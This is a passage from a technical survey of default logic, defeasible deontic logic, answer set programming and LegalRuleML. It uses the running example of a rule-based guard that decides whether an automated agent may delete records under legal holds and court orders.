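In *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, Piazza and Sabatini (2025) argue that reasoning about norms has to be credulous, because sceptical reasoning would exclude viable obligations too early. This is persuasive for duties, since a company facing two conflicting duties needs to know about both, but much less persuasive for permissions. A guard that accepted every permission found in at least one extension would let the agent delete an approved record that is under a legal hold.

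### Writing the exceptions into the defaults

Reiter first claimed that all naturally occurring defaults are normal. Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, withdrew the claim, because defaults that look right in isolation can interact badly. Adults are typically employed and full-time students typically are not, so an adult full-time student gives rise to two extensions, although people would assume that the student has no job. Reiter and Criscuolo removed the unwanted extension by adding the exception to the justification of the default about adults. The result is a *semi-normal* default, whose justification implies its conclusion but may also contain more. The same repair gives:

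- **r1**: record : forbidden ∧ ¬approved / forbidden
- **r2**: record ∧ approved : ¬forbidden ∧ ¬hold / ¬forbidden
- **r3**: record ∧ hold : forbidden / forbidden

If W contains *approved*, r1 cannot apply, and the only extension permits deletion. If W also contains *hold*, r2 cannot apply either, and the only extension forbids it. Unlike the classical version, r1 needs no proof that the owner has not approved. But the company still has to write the exception into r1, and must edit r1 again whenever it adds another exception that permits deletion, so McCarthy's complaint about brain surgery still applies.

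Semi-normal defaults have other drawbacks. A normal theory always has an extension, and adding normal defaults may enlarge an extension but never destroys it, a property called *semi-monotonicity*. Semi-normal theories can lack both properties. Piazza and Sabatini give an abstract example that could describe an on-call rota: Ana is on duty unless Ben is, Ben is unless Chloe is, and Chloe is unless Ana is. Under Reiter's definition, these three defaults have no extension. Because an extension covers the whole theory, adding this rota to the deletion rules would leave those rules without an extension too. Witold Łukaszewicz changed the definition so that a default applies only if its conclusion does not contradict the justification of any default already applied. His version guarantees an extension, and the rota has three, each with one person on duty.

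A second problem is that default logic tests each justification separately. Suppose the legal department reports that customer A or customer B is under a hold but does not yet know which, and the owner has approved deleting both records. "A is not under a hold" and "B is not under a hold" are each consistent with the report, so the semi-normal r2 applies to both records. The single extension then permits the agent to delete both, although one of the customers is certainly under a hold. Several variants of default logic prevent this by requiring the justifications of all applied defaults to be consistent together. One of these variants, cumulative default logic, also has cautious monotonicity, which Reiter's logic lacks. This property means that adding one conclusion to the premises never removes another.

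The company can also avoid the problem within Reiter's logic. Reiter and Criscuolo preferred to keep their representations "as normal as possible", and showed how to do so when the exceptional case is itself untypical. Records are typically not under a hold, so the company can add the normal default record : ¬hold / ¬hold and make ¬hold part of the prerequisite of r2. It can treat approval in r1 the same way. With the either-or report, assuming that A is free of a hold now implies that B is under one, and vice versa. This produces two extensions, each of which permits one deletion and forbids the other. A guard that requires permission in every extension therefore blocks both deletions.

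### Priorities among defaults

With priorities, the company can keep the original, shorter r1. For normal defaults, Brewka and colleagues describe a procedure that can generate every extension. The reasoner puts the defaults in a list and repeatedly applies the first one whose prerequisite it has derived and whose conclusion is new and consistent with its results so far. Different orderings can produce different extensions. A simple way to add priorities is to allow only lists in which the stronger default comes before the weaker one.

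For the deletion example, the list is r3, r2, r1. If the owner approves and there is no hold, r3's prerequisite is not met, r2 permits the deletion, and r1 can no longer apply. If there is a hold, r3 forbids the deletion before the reasoner reaches r2. Each case has a single result, and adding an exception to r1 requires only a new default and its priority.

The method can go wrong when one default supplies the prerequisite of another. Suppose the company adds a default that customers who are suing it are under a legal hold, and places it last because it is only a presumption. Suppose also that an approved record belongs to such a customer. The reasoner has not yet derived a hold, so it passes over r3 and applies r2, which permits the deletion. It then reaches the last default and concludes that there is a hold. Applying r3 now would contradict the permission it has already accepted, so the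 reasoner concludes that the record is under a hold and may be deleted, even though r3 has priority over r2. Placing the presumption first gives the intended answer. Drafters therefore have to rank defaults that establish facts as well as those that directly conflict. Researchers have proposed several rival treatments of priorities, including one in which priorities are formulas that a reasoner can derive. This would suit the articles of Dutch traffic law that only rank other provisions.

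### Adding the erasure order

The court's order adds a fourth default and one certain formula:

- **r4**: record ∧ ordered : required / required
- required → ¬forbidden

The formula is the axiom of standard deontic logic that rules out opposite duties. Suppose the company ranks r4 above r1 but does not rank r3 and r4 against each other. For a record under both a hold and an order, a list that starts with r3 leads to a ban on deleting it, and one that starts with r4 leads to a duty to delete it. Both lists respect the priorities, so both extensions remain. The semi-normal version gives the same two extensions once ¬*ordered* is added to the justification of r1.

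A sceptical reasoner accepts neither the ban nor the duty, but it accepts "forbidden or required" because each extension contains one of the two. It can therefore conclude that the deletion is not a matter of indifference. Whether the property "deletion is never permitted under a legal hold" still holds after the new rule is added depends on its exact wording. The property fails if it means that no extension contains the permission, but holds if it means that not all extensions contain it.

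Reiter and Criscuolo proposed a repair for conflicts of this kind. In their example, Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not, and they wanted to assume nothing about a Quaker who is also a Republican. They made each group an exception to the other's default. The same repair here would make r3 apply unless there is an order, and r4 apply unless there is a legal hold. A record subject to both would then have a single extension, which contains neither the ban nor the duty. Assuming nothing about a person's pacifism is harmless, but in a rule set the absence of a prohibition is a weak permission. A guard that blocks only forbidden deletions would therefore allow the record to be deleted.

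### Proofs that contain refutations

A classical proof shows that a conclusion follows from premises. To apply a default, a reasoner must also show that the negation of its justification does not follow. A certificate for a default conclusion must therefore include refutations.

*Sequent calculi*, which Gerhard Gentzen introduced in the 1930s, are proof systems whose lines have the form Γ ⊢ Δ, meaning that whenever all the formulas in Γ are true, at least one in Δ is true. An *antisequent*, Γ ⊣ Δ, means that some assignment of truth values makes every formula in Γ true and every formula in Δ false. *Sequent-Type Proof Systems for Three-Valued Default Logic* (2019) traces the use of antisequents in default logic to Piero Bonatti, who built a calculus for credulous reasoning that covers all propositional defaults, not just normal ones. Bonatti and Olivetti added a calculus for sceptical reasoning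 in *Sequent calculi for propositional nonmonotonic logics* (2002). These systems combine ordinary sequents, antisequents and a third kind of line for the default conclusions.

Take the semi-normal r1 to r3 and a record about which nothing else is known. Without the calculus's bookkeeping, a certificate for the ban needs four lines:

1. record ⊢ record
2. record, forbidden ⊣ ¬(forbidden ∧ ¬approved)
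3. record, forbidden ⊣ record ∧ approved
4. record, forbidden ⊣ record ∧ hold

Line 1 establishes r1's prerequisite, and line 2 shows that r1's justification is consistent with the proposed extension. Lines 3 and 4 show that the prerequisites of r2 and r3 are unmet, so the extension leaves out nothing it should contain. A checker can confirm all three refutations with one assignment, in which *record* and *forbidden* are true and *approved* and *hold* are false.

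If the owner approves, *approved* is added to the formulas on the left and line 2 becomes false. Adding a formula on the left can never make a true ordinary sequent, such as line 1, false. The refutations show only what the accepted information does not imply. Line 4 shows that it does not imply a hold, but one may still exist.

Lines 3 and 4 are needed because an extension must include the conclusion of every default that applies. Brewka and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, a prover has to examine every default in the theory, including those unrelated to the question. Piazza and Sabatini avoid this by using Łukaszewicz's definition. In their system, each line carries two sets of formulas, which record what must and must not follow from the premises for the defaults used so far to apply. One of their examples is a rule that a man who prays ought to wear tefillin, unless it is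 night. The exception "it is night" stays attached to every line that depends on the rule. Similarly, every conclusion that relied on r2 would carry the condition that a hold must not be derivable, so a checker could test that condition without examining the rest of the rule set. Piazza and Sabatini prove that their calculus captures all credulous conclusions under this definition, but it does not establish what all extensions contain.

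### How hard the reasoning is

For propositional rules, which have no variables, a program can always work out the answer, but doing so is probably harder than classical reasoning. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. At the *second level of the polynomial hierarchy*, the check may also use a solver for NP problems. This level includes the class Σ₂ᵖ, where every "yes" has such evidence, and the class Π₂ᵖ, where every "no" does.

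Georg Gottlob and Jonathan Stillman showed independently in 1992 that deciding whether a default theory has an extension is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, which means that it is as hard as any problem in that class. Deciding whether some extension contains a given formula is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and deciding whether all extensions contain it is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Safety properties are usually claims about all extensions. One counterexample refutes such a claim, but a proof may have to deal with exponentially many extensions.

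Brewka and colleagues trace the difficulty of default reasoning to two independent sources: the classical reasoning needed to test prerequisites and consistency, and the choice of which defaults to apply. Even if every classical question took a single step, the choice of defaults would still make the problem as hard as those in NP or co-NP. However, default theories can express some knowledge exponentially more compactly than classical formulas can.

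Simpler rules can make the task easier. *The Complexity of Reasoning for Fragments of Default Logic* (Beyersdorff, Meier and colleagues, 2008) classifies every restriction on the connectives that the formulas may use. Depending on the restriction, deciding whether an extension exists falls into one of six levels of difficulty, from Σ₂ᵖ-complete down to trivial. If each part of a default is a single fact or its negation, for example, the problem is NP-complete. All these results describe the worst case, and any computer can easily handle a rule set of four defaults.

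First-order logic, which has variables and can express claims about every record, raises a more serious obstacle. Classical first-order logic is *semi-decidable*: a systematic search will eventually find a proof of any valid formula, but may run forever on an invalid one. First-order default logic is not even semi-decidable, because applying a default requires confirming that something is not provable, and no procedure can always do that. Therefore, no system of finite, checkable certificates can cover all the true claims about first-order default theories. If one did, a program could find the certificate for any true claim by trying every possible text in turn, and the logic would be semi-decidable. A company with a finite database can avoid the obstacle by copying each rule for each record, which makes the theory propositional.

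### Answer set programming

*Answer set programming* is a form of logic programming in which rules can depend on the absence of a proof. Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz introduced the underlying definition in 1988, and Brewka and colleagues note that its connection with default logic turned out to be a direct one. The deletion example takes four rules, in the order r1 to r4:

```
forbidden(X) :- record(X), not approved(X), not ordered(X).
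permitted(X) :- record(X), approved(X), not hold(X).
forbidden(X) :- record(X), hold(X), not required(X).
required(X)  :- record(X), ordered(X), not forbidden(X).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and `not b` means that b cannot be derived from the program. A rule "c if a and not b" corresponds to the default a : ¬b / c. Solvers replace X with each record in turn, then search for *answer sets*, which correspond to extensions. To check a guessed set, one deletes every rule with a `not` condition that the guess contradicts, drops the remaining `not` conditions, and derives everything that follows from the facts and the simplified rules. If the result equals the guess, the guess is an answer set.

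For a record under both a hold and an erasure order, one guess is that deletion is required. The facts eliminate the first rule, which needs `not ordered`, and the second, which needs `not hold`. The guess eliminates the third, which needs `not required`. Only the fourth rule remains, and it yields *required*, so the guess passes. The guess that deletion is forbidden passes in the same way through the third rule. The solver returns both answer sets, and the programmer has to decide what the agent should do with them.

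Because the parts of these rules are simple facts, the solver avoids the classical source of difficulty. Deciding whether such a program has an answer set is NP-complete once constants have replaced the variables. Two programs with the same answer sets may differ after the same rule is added to both, so they are not always interchangeable. Programs that never differ in this way are *strongly equivalent*. Catala, a programming language for legislation, is also executable and related to default logic, through constructs called default terms.

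### Tuning the rules to fit the answers

Kyburg and Teng, in *Evaluating Defaults*, accuse the method of circularity. People write defaults that look right, get a wrong result, and then "tweak the rules until they give us those results". If the person writing the defaults has to know the right conclusions first, the logic gives no independent reason to believe them. Mott, in *Default non-monotonic logic*, reviews a related criticism by Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott. In their best-known example, someone loads a gun, waits and fires it at a man. If the defaults say that things stay as they are, the man dies in one extension, as expected, but in another the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and he survives. The unwanted extension is just as legitimate by Reiter's definition.

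Kyburg and Teng observe that the form of the defaults cannot determine which extension is right. For example, if the defaults are that birds fly and that penguins do not, the second should take precedence for a bird that is a penguin. Replacing "penguin" with "animal" leaves the form of the defaults unchanged, but the first should then take precedence for a bird that is an animal.

*On the Comparison of Theories* (Poole, 1985) proposes preferring the answer that rests on the most specific knowledge, as a general principle in place of case-by-case repairs. All penguins are birds and all birds are animals, so the principle gives the right result in both cases. It also places r2 above r1, since approved records are a special kind of record. But, like Holton's definition of superseding, it can't rank r3 against r2 or r4. Kyburg and Teng make the same point using Reiter and Criscuolo's example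 of adult students.

Their own remedy is statistical. They call a default valid at an error tolerance δ if, given the known frequencies, its conclusion is false in at most a proportion δ of the relevant possible situations, whatever evidence the default applies to. The frequencies also determine which exceptions a default has to name. If all we know about red birds is that at least half of them fly, this is compatible with the rate for birds in general, so the general default still covers them. If data show that a smaller proportion of red birds fly than of birds in general, the default must exclude them.

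This remedy suits some of the company's defaults. The assumption that a record without a hold flag is not under a hold is a factual claim, so an audit could measure how often it is wrong. If 3 in 100 unflagged records turned out to be under a hold and the company tolerated only 1 in 1,000, it should drop the default. But counting records can't show whether r3 should take priority over r4. The lawyers have to decide that before anyone writes the priority, and adjusting the rules until they produce the lawyers' answer is ordinary drafting. The circularity matters if the company then cites the rules' output as evidence that the lawyers chose well.

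## Defeasible logic and its deontic extension

The philosopher Donald Nute developed defeasible logic to be easy to run on a computer. When a conflict is unresolved, defeasible logic produces a single set of conclusions that leaves out the disputed ones, whereas default logic produces several extensions. Maher illustrates the difference in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* with two bare rules, one for *a* and one for ¬*a*. A reasoner may apply either rule in default logic, but can apply neither in defeasible logic because the rules block each other.

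### Rules, defeaters and proofs

In *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*, Antoniou, Billington and colleagues build the logic from five parts. Most involve *literals*, which are simple statements such as *hold* or their negations, such as ¬*hold*.

- **Facts** are literals that the reasoner treats as certain.
- **Strict rules**, written A → q, work as in classical logic when their conditions are certain.
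- **Defeasible rules**, written A ⇒ q, support q unless something defeats them.
- **Defeaters**, written A ⤳ q, can block the opposite of q but can't establish q. "If an animal is heavy, it might not fly" is a reason not to conclude that a heavy bird flies, but it doesn't show that the bird is flightless.
- **Superiority**, written r > s, is the logic's name for priority. It matters only between rules with opposite conclusions, and it must not run in a circle.

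The first three rules of the deletion example become:

```
r1: record            ⇒ forbidden
r2: record, approved  ⇒ ¬forbidden
r3: record, hold      ⇒ forbidden
r2 > r1,  r3 > r2
```

A proof is a finite list of literals with tags. The tag +Δq means that facts and strict rules alone prove q, and −Δq means that they demonstrably do not. The tags +∂q and −∂q mean the same for *defeasible* proof, which may use all the rules. Writing ∼q for the opposite of q, a proof may add the line +∂q in two situations:

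1. The proof already contains +Δq.
2. The following three conditions all hold:
   - (a) Some strict or defeasible rule for q has only conditions that the proof has tagged +∂.
   - (b) The proof contains −Δ∼q.
   - (c) For every rule s for ∼q, defeaters included, either the proof has tagged some condition of s with −∂, or there is a strict or defeasible rule t for q such that t > s and the proof has tagged all of t's conditions with +∂.

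The condition for −∂q is the systematic negation of this one. The proof must contain −Δq, and at least one of the requirements (a) to (c) must demonstrably fail.

Suppose the owner has approved and nobody has mentioned a hold, so that the facts are *record* and *approved*. The proof that deletion is permitted runs:

1. +Δ and +∂ for *record* and *approved*, because they are facts.
2. −Δ*hold* and −∂*hold*, because *hold* is not a fact and no rule concludes it.
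3. −Δ*forbidden*, because it is not a fact and no strict rule concludes it.
4. +∂¬*forbidden*. Rule r2 applies, it beats r1, and line 2 disposes of r3.

If the record is under a hold and the owner has not approved, r1 and r3 both support the ban. Only r2 opposes it, and −∂*approved* makes r2 inapplicable, so +∂*forbidden* follows. With both approval and a hold, r2 applies, but so does r3, which beats it. The ban is again provable, and so is −∂¬*forbidden*, because no rule for permission beats r3.

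The logic also avoids a problem in prioritised default logic, where the reasoner permitted a deletion before it reached the presumption that customers suing the company are under a hold. Here the presumption is a fourth rule, *suing* ⇒ *hold*. A proof can't use r2 to permit the deletion until it has dealt with r3, and it can't dismiss r3 by showing −∂*hold*, because the presumption yields +∂*hold*. The ban therefore follows without any need to rank the presumption.

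A strict rule whose conditions are only defeasibly provable has no more force than a defeasible rule. Suppose the company makes r3 strict and deletes "r3 > r2" because it seems redundant. If an approved record's hold is only presumed, r2 and r3 then block each other, and neither the ban nor the permission is provable.

Circular rules can also leave a literal undecided. From the single rule p ⇒ p, a reasoner can derive neither +∂p nor −∂p. If the company's rules put a record under a hold whenever its backup is under one, and vice versa, the reasoner can't determine whether an approved record may be deleted. Antoniou, Billington and colleagues (2005), in *Embedding Defeasible Logic into Logic Programming*, prove that every literal can be either proved or shown to be unprovable if no literal depends on itself through a chain of rules. They also restate Billington's earlier result that defeasible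 reasoning never makes both q and ¬q provable unless the facts and strict rules already do. Conflicting defeasible rules therefore can't introduce a contradiction, which in classical logic would make every statement provable.

### Teams of rules and conflicting evidence

Requirement (c) allows *team defeat*, in which different supporting rules can defeat different opposing rules. Antoniou and colleagues illustrate this with the platypus. It is a monotreme and has fur, which are reasons to call it a mammal, but it also lays eggs and has a bill, which are reasons not to. The monotreme rule outranks the egg-laying rule, and the fur rule outranks the bill rule. Neither supporting rule defeats both opposing rules, but together they do, so it follows that the platypus is a mammal.

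Suppose the company adds a ban on deleting invoices that only the finance director's approval overrides. If the owner and the finance director both approve deleting an invoice that is also a customer record, the deletion is permitted under team defeat. In variants of the logic without team defeat, a single rule has to beat all its opponents, so the deletion is not provably permitted. Team defeat gives the right answer if the company means each approval to lift one particular ban.

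A second choice, whether to block or propagate ambiguity, matters more for safety. Governatori and Maher (2017), in *Annotated Defeasible Logic*, describe a trial with two equally reliable pieces of evidence, one that the defendant was responsible and one that he was not. Responsibility would establish guilt, and otherwise the law presumes innocence. Neither responsibility nor its opposite is provable, so responsibility is *ambiguous*. The logic defined above uses *ambiguity blocking*, which stops the ambiguity at responsibility. The rule for guilt fails, nothing opposes the presumption of innocence, and the verdict is not guilty. Under *ambiguity propagation*, an unrefuted argument can still block a conclusion further along, so neither guilt nor innocence is provable.

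The same thing can happen with a legal hold. Suppose the database flag shows a hold on an approved record, an email reports that the hold has ended, and neither source has priority. With ambiguity blocking, *hold* is not provable, so r3 does not apply and r2 permits the deletion. With ambiguity propagation, the flag still gives r3 enough support to block r2. Neither the permission nor the ban is then provable, so a guard that requires proof of permission will refuse the deletion. Propagation is the safer setting for actions that nobody can undo, though it gives fewer answers (*Interdefinability of defeasible logic and logic programming under the well-founded semantics*, 2011). A priority between the two sources would remove the ambiguity.

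The right treatment of ambiguity can vary within one rule set. Governatori and Maher add a rule that people found innocent receive compensation, and a weaker default that nobody does. If ambiguity is blocked throughout, a defendant whom the evidence never cleared receives compensation. If it is propagated throughout, the claim is left undecided. They want to decide innocence under propagation, which is stricter, and then the compensation claim under blocking, so their logic lets a drafter attach a standard of proof to each condition of a rule. Antoniou, Billington and colleagues had already argued in *A Flexible Framework for Defeasible Logics* that no single logic with a fixed meaning is likely to suit every problem, since reasonable people disagree about the right conclusions even when they share a notation.

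### Why the conclusions come quickly

Maher proved that a program can compute all the conclusions of a propositional defeasible theory in time proportional to the number of symbols in it. The program works as follows:

1. Translate the theory into an equivalent one without defeaters or priorities. The translation adds rules and literals, but the theory grows by no more than a constant factor.
2. Whenever a literal turns out to be provable, delete it from the conditions of every rule. Whenever a literal turns out to be unprovable, delete every rule that has it as a condition.
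3. If a rule has no conditions left, record that there is a reason for its conclusion. If a literal has no rules left, record that there is no reason for it.
4. Mark q provable once there is a reason for q, no reason for ∼q, and no strict proof of ∼q. Mark q unprovable once it has no strict proof and either has no reason or faces a reason for ∼q. Then return to step 2.

The program stores links from each literal to the rules that contain it, so it never searches for those rules. It deletes each occurrence of a literal at most once, which keeps the total work proportional to the size of the theory.

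Several features of the logic make this possible. Only rules for ∼q can conflict with rules for q, so all possible conflicts can be identified before the program starts. The program doesn't look for loops, and it can translate the priorities away with little computation. Sceptical reasoning in default logic, by contrast, is co-NP-hard even with very simple defaults and facts, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Deimos, an early implementation of defeasible logic, could answer queries over hundreds of thousands of rules.

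The result covers rules without variables, so a company with a million records would need a million copies of each rule, and a trillion copies of a rule that compares two records. For a related logic designed for large data sets, *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) reports linear complexity in the propositional case but exponential complexity for arbitrary theories.

The program also works from one set of facts at a time, but a property such as "deletion is never permitted under a legal hold" concerns every combination of facts. Because the program runs in linear time, a user can quickly check a suspected counterexample. Proving the property still requires an argument that covers all the combinations.

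### Adding obligation and permission

So far *forbidden* has been an ordinary literal, and the logic has no notion of an agent breaking a rule. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, add obligations and permissions while keeping linear complexity. Each rule now shows what it produces: ⇒O gives an obligation and ⇒P a permission. With the court's order included, the rule set is:

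```
r1: record            ⇒O ¬delete
r2: record, approved  ⇒P delete
r3: record, hold      ⇒O ¬delete
r4: record, ordered   ⇒O delete
r2 > r1,  r3 > r2,  r4 > r1
```

The tag +∂O q means that q is provably obligatory, and +∂P q that it is provably permitted. As with +∂, proving +∂O q requires an applicable rule for q, here an obligation rule, and every rule for ∼q must be inapplicable or defeated. Any stronger applicable rule for q defeats an opposing obligation rule, but if the opposing rule is a permission or a defeater, the stronger rule must be an obligation. To prove +∂P q, a reasoner needs an applicable permission rule for q and has to show only that obligation rules for ∼q are inapplicable or defeated. Permissions do not conflict with each other, since an agent may be free both to do something and not to do it.

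These definitions make strong and weak permission exact. An act q is strongly permitted if +∂P q is provable, and weakly permitted if −∂O ∼q is provable, meaning that the rule set can be shown to yield no duty to refrain from q. Strong permission implies weak permission. r2 gives a strong permission to delete a record that the owner has approved for deletion and that is under no hold. Deleting a temporary file that no rule mentions is only weakly permitted.

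Governatori and colleagues compare three ways to write an exception that permits something. The first is an obligation that overrides the ban. If the rule for a sign allowing U-turns at traffic lights, where they are otherwise forbidden, is written this way, drivers who see the sign have to make a U-turn. The example for the other two is a weekend ban on private cars when air pollution is high, with an exception for emergencies. A defeater removes this ban in an emergency without imposing an obligation. A permission rule does the same and can also list fallback permissions in order of preference. In the basic form of the logic, a defeater supports no conclusion, so an approved deletion would be only weakly permitted, like the deletion of the temporary file. Governatori and colleagues therefore also offer definitions under which a defeater can prove a strong permission.

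### Exceptions and violations

A contrary-to-duty obligation arises when somebody has violated another duty. The logic writes it with the *compensation operator* ⊗. A rule with the conclusion a ⊗ b makes *a* obligatory, and if the agent fails to do *a*, it makes *b* obligatory. The company could extend its first rule like this:

```
r1: record ⇒O ¬delete ⊗ restore
```

The duty to restore the record arises only if the duty not to delete it is provable and the agent has not fulfilled that duty. A log entry showing that the agent deleted the record would establish the second condition.

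- If the owner had approved, r2 beats r1, and the proof contains −∂O ¬*delete*. There was no duty to break, so no duty to restore arises.
- If the owner had not approved, the proof contains +∂O ¬*delete*. The agent broke this duty, and the proof goes on to +∂O *restore*.

A duty still holds when it is violated, whereas an exception removes it. A proof can contain both the duty not to delete and the fact of the deletion without contradiction.

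Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act of 2009 has this structure. Section 29 forbids anyone to engage in credit activities without a licence and sets the penalties. Governatori and colleagues write the ban and its civil penalty as one rule with ⊗, and the licence as a stronger rule that permits the activity, so only an unlicensed lender owes the 2,000 penalty units.

Under their formal condition, a duty counts as unfulfilled unless the facts include its fulfilment, which programmers could easily miss. If the log records only deletions, there is no fact ¬*delete* for an intact record, so the rule above produces a duty to restore it. The system that supplies the facts must therefore include ¬*delete* when the agent has not deleted the record.

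Governatori and colleagues also say that an agent who compensates for a violation has complied with the norm, though to a lower degree. Their example is a customer who misses a seven-day deadline and then pays with interest, as the contract provides. This suits a contract in which late payment is a priced option, but it suits a database less well, because an agent could delete a thousand records, restore them from a backup and count as compliant. With separate rules for the ban on deletion and the duty to restore, the deletion would still count as a violation.

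### A legal hold and a court order

Suppose a record is under a legal hold, a court has ordered the company to erase it, and the company has not ranked r3 against r4. Since r4 applies and requires deletion, the ban can be proved only if a rule against deletion beats r4. None does, so the proof contains −∂O ¬*delete*. By the same reasoning about r3, it also contains −∂O *delete*. Because the logic yields neither the ban nor the duty to delete, deleting and keeping the record are both weakly permitted. Neither is strongly permitted, because the only permission rule is r2, and r3 beats it even if the owner approves.

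| Facts about the record | Duty | Deletion strongly permitted | Deletion weakly permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| no others | keep | no | no |
| approved | none | yes | yes |
| hold, with or without approval | keep | no | no |
| order, no approval or hold | delete | no | yes |
| hold and order, with or without approval | none | no | yes |

Governatori and colleagues get the same result for a vehicle at a park gate, where one rule forbids vehicles to enter and another requires them to enter in an emergency. If neither rule has priority over the other, the driver may enter or stay out.

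This is a bad way for a safety rule to fail. The hold alone would have protected the record, but adding a second duty removed that protection, even though nobody decided that the second duty should win. The certificate "deletion is never permitted under a legal hold" is true of this rule set for strong permission and false for weak permission.

Some systems test only for provable prohibitions. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, trained a program to play a version of Pac-Man while obeying rules that amounted to a ban on eating ghosts. At each step, a supervisor translated the state of the game and the rules into a defeasible deontic theory, and a theorem prover checked whether the chosen move was provably forbidden. If it was, the program received a punishment. The program learned to leave the ghosts alone whatever the size of the punishment.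 A database agent trained with the same test would get no punishment for deleting the disputed record.

Requiring a strong permission closes this gap, but it also makes the guard block undisputed court orders. In the fourth row of the table, the court has ordered the deletion and nothing conflicts with that order, but no permission rule applies. The guard would block the deletion because, in this logic, a duty to do something does not imply a strong permission to do it. A better guard allows a deletion if either a strong permission or a duty to delete is provable. It blocks the deletion in the last row, where it should also alert a person because keeping the record may put the company in contempt of court.

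The guard can use the proof to tell why deletion is permitted. −∂O ¬*delete* holds for a temporary file because no rule against deletion applies, and for the disputed record because r4 applies and nothing beats it. Deleting either file is weakly but not strongly permitted, but the guard could use this difference to send only the disputed record to the lawyers.

The logic still derives no violation whether the agent deletes or keeps the disputed record, even though the company has either destroyed evidence or disobeyed a court. If the agent deletes the record, the logic also derives no duty to restore it.

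### Logics that keep both duties

Two recent systems preserve the conflicting duties. Piazza and Sabatini designed the first, which uses the annotated proofs described above for defaults, for agents whose norms are unstable and often conflict. They treat obligations and permissions as further rules of inference and define *deontic extensions*, modelled on Łukaszewicz's extensions. Because the approach is credulous, one proof can lead to the duty to keep the disputed record and another to the duty to delete it. The conditions attached to each proof would show a lawyer what could remove the duty it supports.

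Their premises can also be any propositional formulas, whereas the facts of a defeasible theory are single literals. The legal department's report that customer A or customer B is under a hold can therefore be a premise here, although it has no direct translation into defeasible logic. But the either-or problem from default logic remains, because Łukaszewicz's definition also tests each justification separately.

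The calculus takes more computation. It contains classical propositional logic, where deciding whether a formula is valid is co-NP-complete, so it cannot run in linear time unless P equals NP. A permission also counts even if only one extension contains it, so a guard would need a further check on every permission before acting on it.

*Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (Parent, 2026) starts from a different tradition, which ranks possible worlds from better to worse. In its classical form, "if A, B is obligatory" is true when B holds in all the best worlds where A does. The logician John Horty objected that this handles exceptions badly. Suppose deletion is forbidden in general but obligatory if a court orders it. Then the best worlds overall contain no deletion, while the best worlds with a court order all contain one. The best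 worlds overall therefore contain no court orders, which implies that there ought to be none. In Horty's own example, etiquette forbids eating with one's fingers except when eating asparagus, and the same reasoning implies that nobody ought to serve asparagus. Parent calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception. One earlier repair avoids it only by losing the general ban, an effect known as *drowning*.

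Parent ranks worlds in two ways, by how good they are and by how normal they are. A world is at least as good as another if every duty violated in it is also violated in the other, and a general duty doesn't count as violated where a more specific one overrides it. "If A, B is obligatory" is true if at least one of the most normal worlds where A and B hold is not equalled or bettered by any of the most normal worlds where A holds and B does not. In the deletion example, the company adds that court orders are normally absent. The general ban still holds, because the most normal worlds with a deletion have no order, so the deletion violates r1. Court orders are not forbidden, because a world where the company obeys an order contains no violation and is as good as a world without an order.

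This system derives conditional duties, such as "if there is an order and a hold, deletion is obligatory", whereas defeasible logic gives verdicts only for the facts supplied. It also automatically identifies which rules are exceptions. One duty overrides another if the two conflict, its condition is more specific, and that condition is compatible with obeying the other duty. "If you kill, kill gently" fails the last test against "do not kill", because someone who kills has already disobeyed that duty, so it is a contrary-to-duty obligation and not an exception. In defeasible logic, the drafter must mark this difference with ⊗ or a priority.

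Neither r3 nor r4 overrides the other, because neither is more specific. If deleting the record and keeping it are each possible, Parent's theorem on strengthening conditions implies that both are obligatory when there is a hold and an order. His truth condition allows such conflicting obligations without making everything else obligatory.

In return, the drafter must state what is normal. Parent's guarantee against drowning requires, among other things, a statement that each overriding condition is normally absent. As in Poole's proposal for default logic, the priorities come from specificity, which can't place r3 above r2. The rankings also compare possible worlds, whose number doubles with each independent fact.

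Preference-based logics in general also struggle to derive an actual duty from a conditional duty and the relevant facts, as Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) note in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*. A guard needs that actual duty at the moment of decision. Their logic derives it directly and allows an act to be both obligatory and forbidden. Each norm has a weight, and the agent chooses the action with the lowest total weight of violations. Checking whether a set of formulas in the logic's basic form is satisfiable is NP-complete. To apply this logic to the disputed record, the company would have to assign weights to the hold and the court's order, which requires the authority to rank the two duties.

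## Languages for encoding law: LegalRuleML and Catala

A theory in defeasible logic contains r3 and its priority over r2, but not the paragraph of company policy that r3 comes from, the date it took effect, the countries where it applies or who formalised it. The company's lawyers need these details, for example to find every rule that depends on a paragraph when someone amends it. Languages for encoding law attach such details to the rules, and some also turn the rules into a program.

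LegalRuleML is a file format for encoding law, which the standards body OASIS approved in August 2021. It uses XML, a notation that encloses each piece of data in labelled tags. OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021) extends RuleML, an older XML format for rules, with features for legal norms.

### Sources, dates and authors

In LegalRuleML, an `Association` element links rules to the texts they formalise. One paragraph can give rise to several rules, one rule can draw on several paragraphs, and a link can start from a single condition inside a rule. OASIS argues for keeping these links partly because only the text is legally binding, so anyone who doubts a formal rule has to go back to it. OASIS also notes that when legislators amend the text, there is usually no automatic way to update the rules, so people need the links to find the rules to review.

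Other elements record the jurisdiction, the authority behind the norm, and who wrote the formal version and in what capacity. Separate dates show when a norm comes into force, when it has effect and when it applies. The specification uses the example of the US law on copyright damages, where the minimum award rose from $250 to $500 and later to $750. If the file contains a dated version of each penalty, a reasoner can pick the amount that applied at the time of the infringement.

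### The deletion rules in LegalRuleML

Suppose r3 comes from section 4 of the company's retention policy. In a simplified form of the markup, r1 to r3 look like this:

```
<lrml:Association>
  <lrml:appliesSource keyref="#retention-policy-4"/>
  <lrml:toTarget keyref="#r3"/>
</lrml:Association>

<lrml:Override over="#r2" under="#r1"/>
<lrml:Override over="#r3" under="#r2"/>

<lrml:PrescriptiveStatement key="r1">
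  <ruleml:if> record(X) </ruleml:if>
  <ruleml:then><lrml:Prohibition> delete(X) </lrml:Prohibition></ruleml:then>
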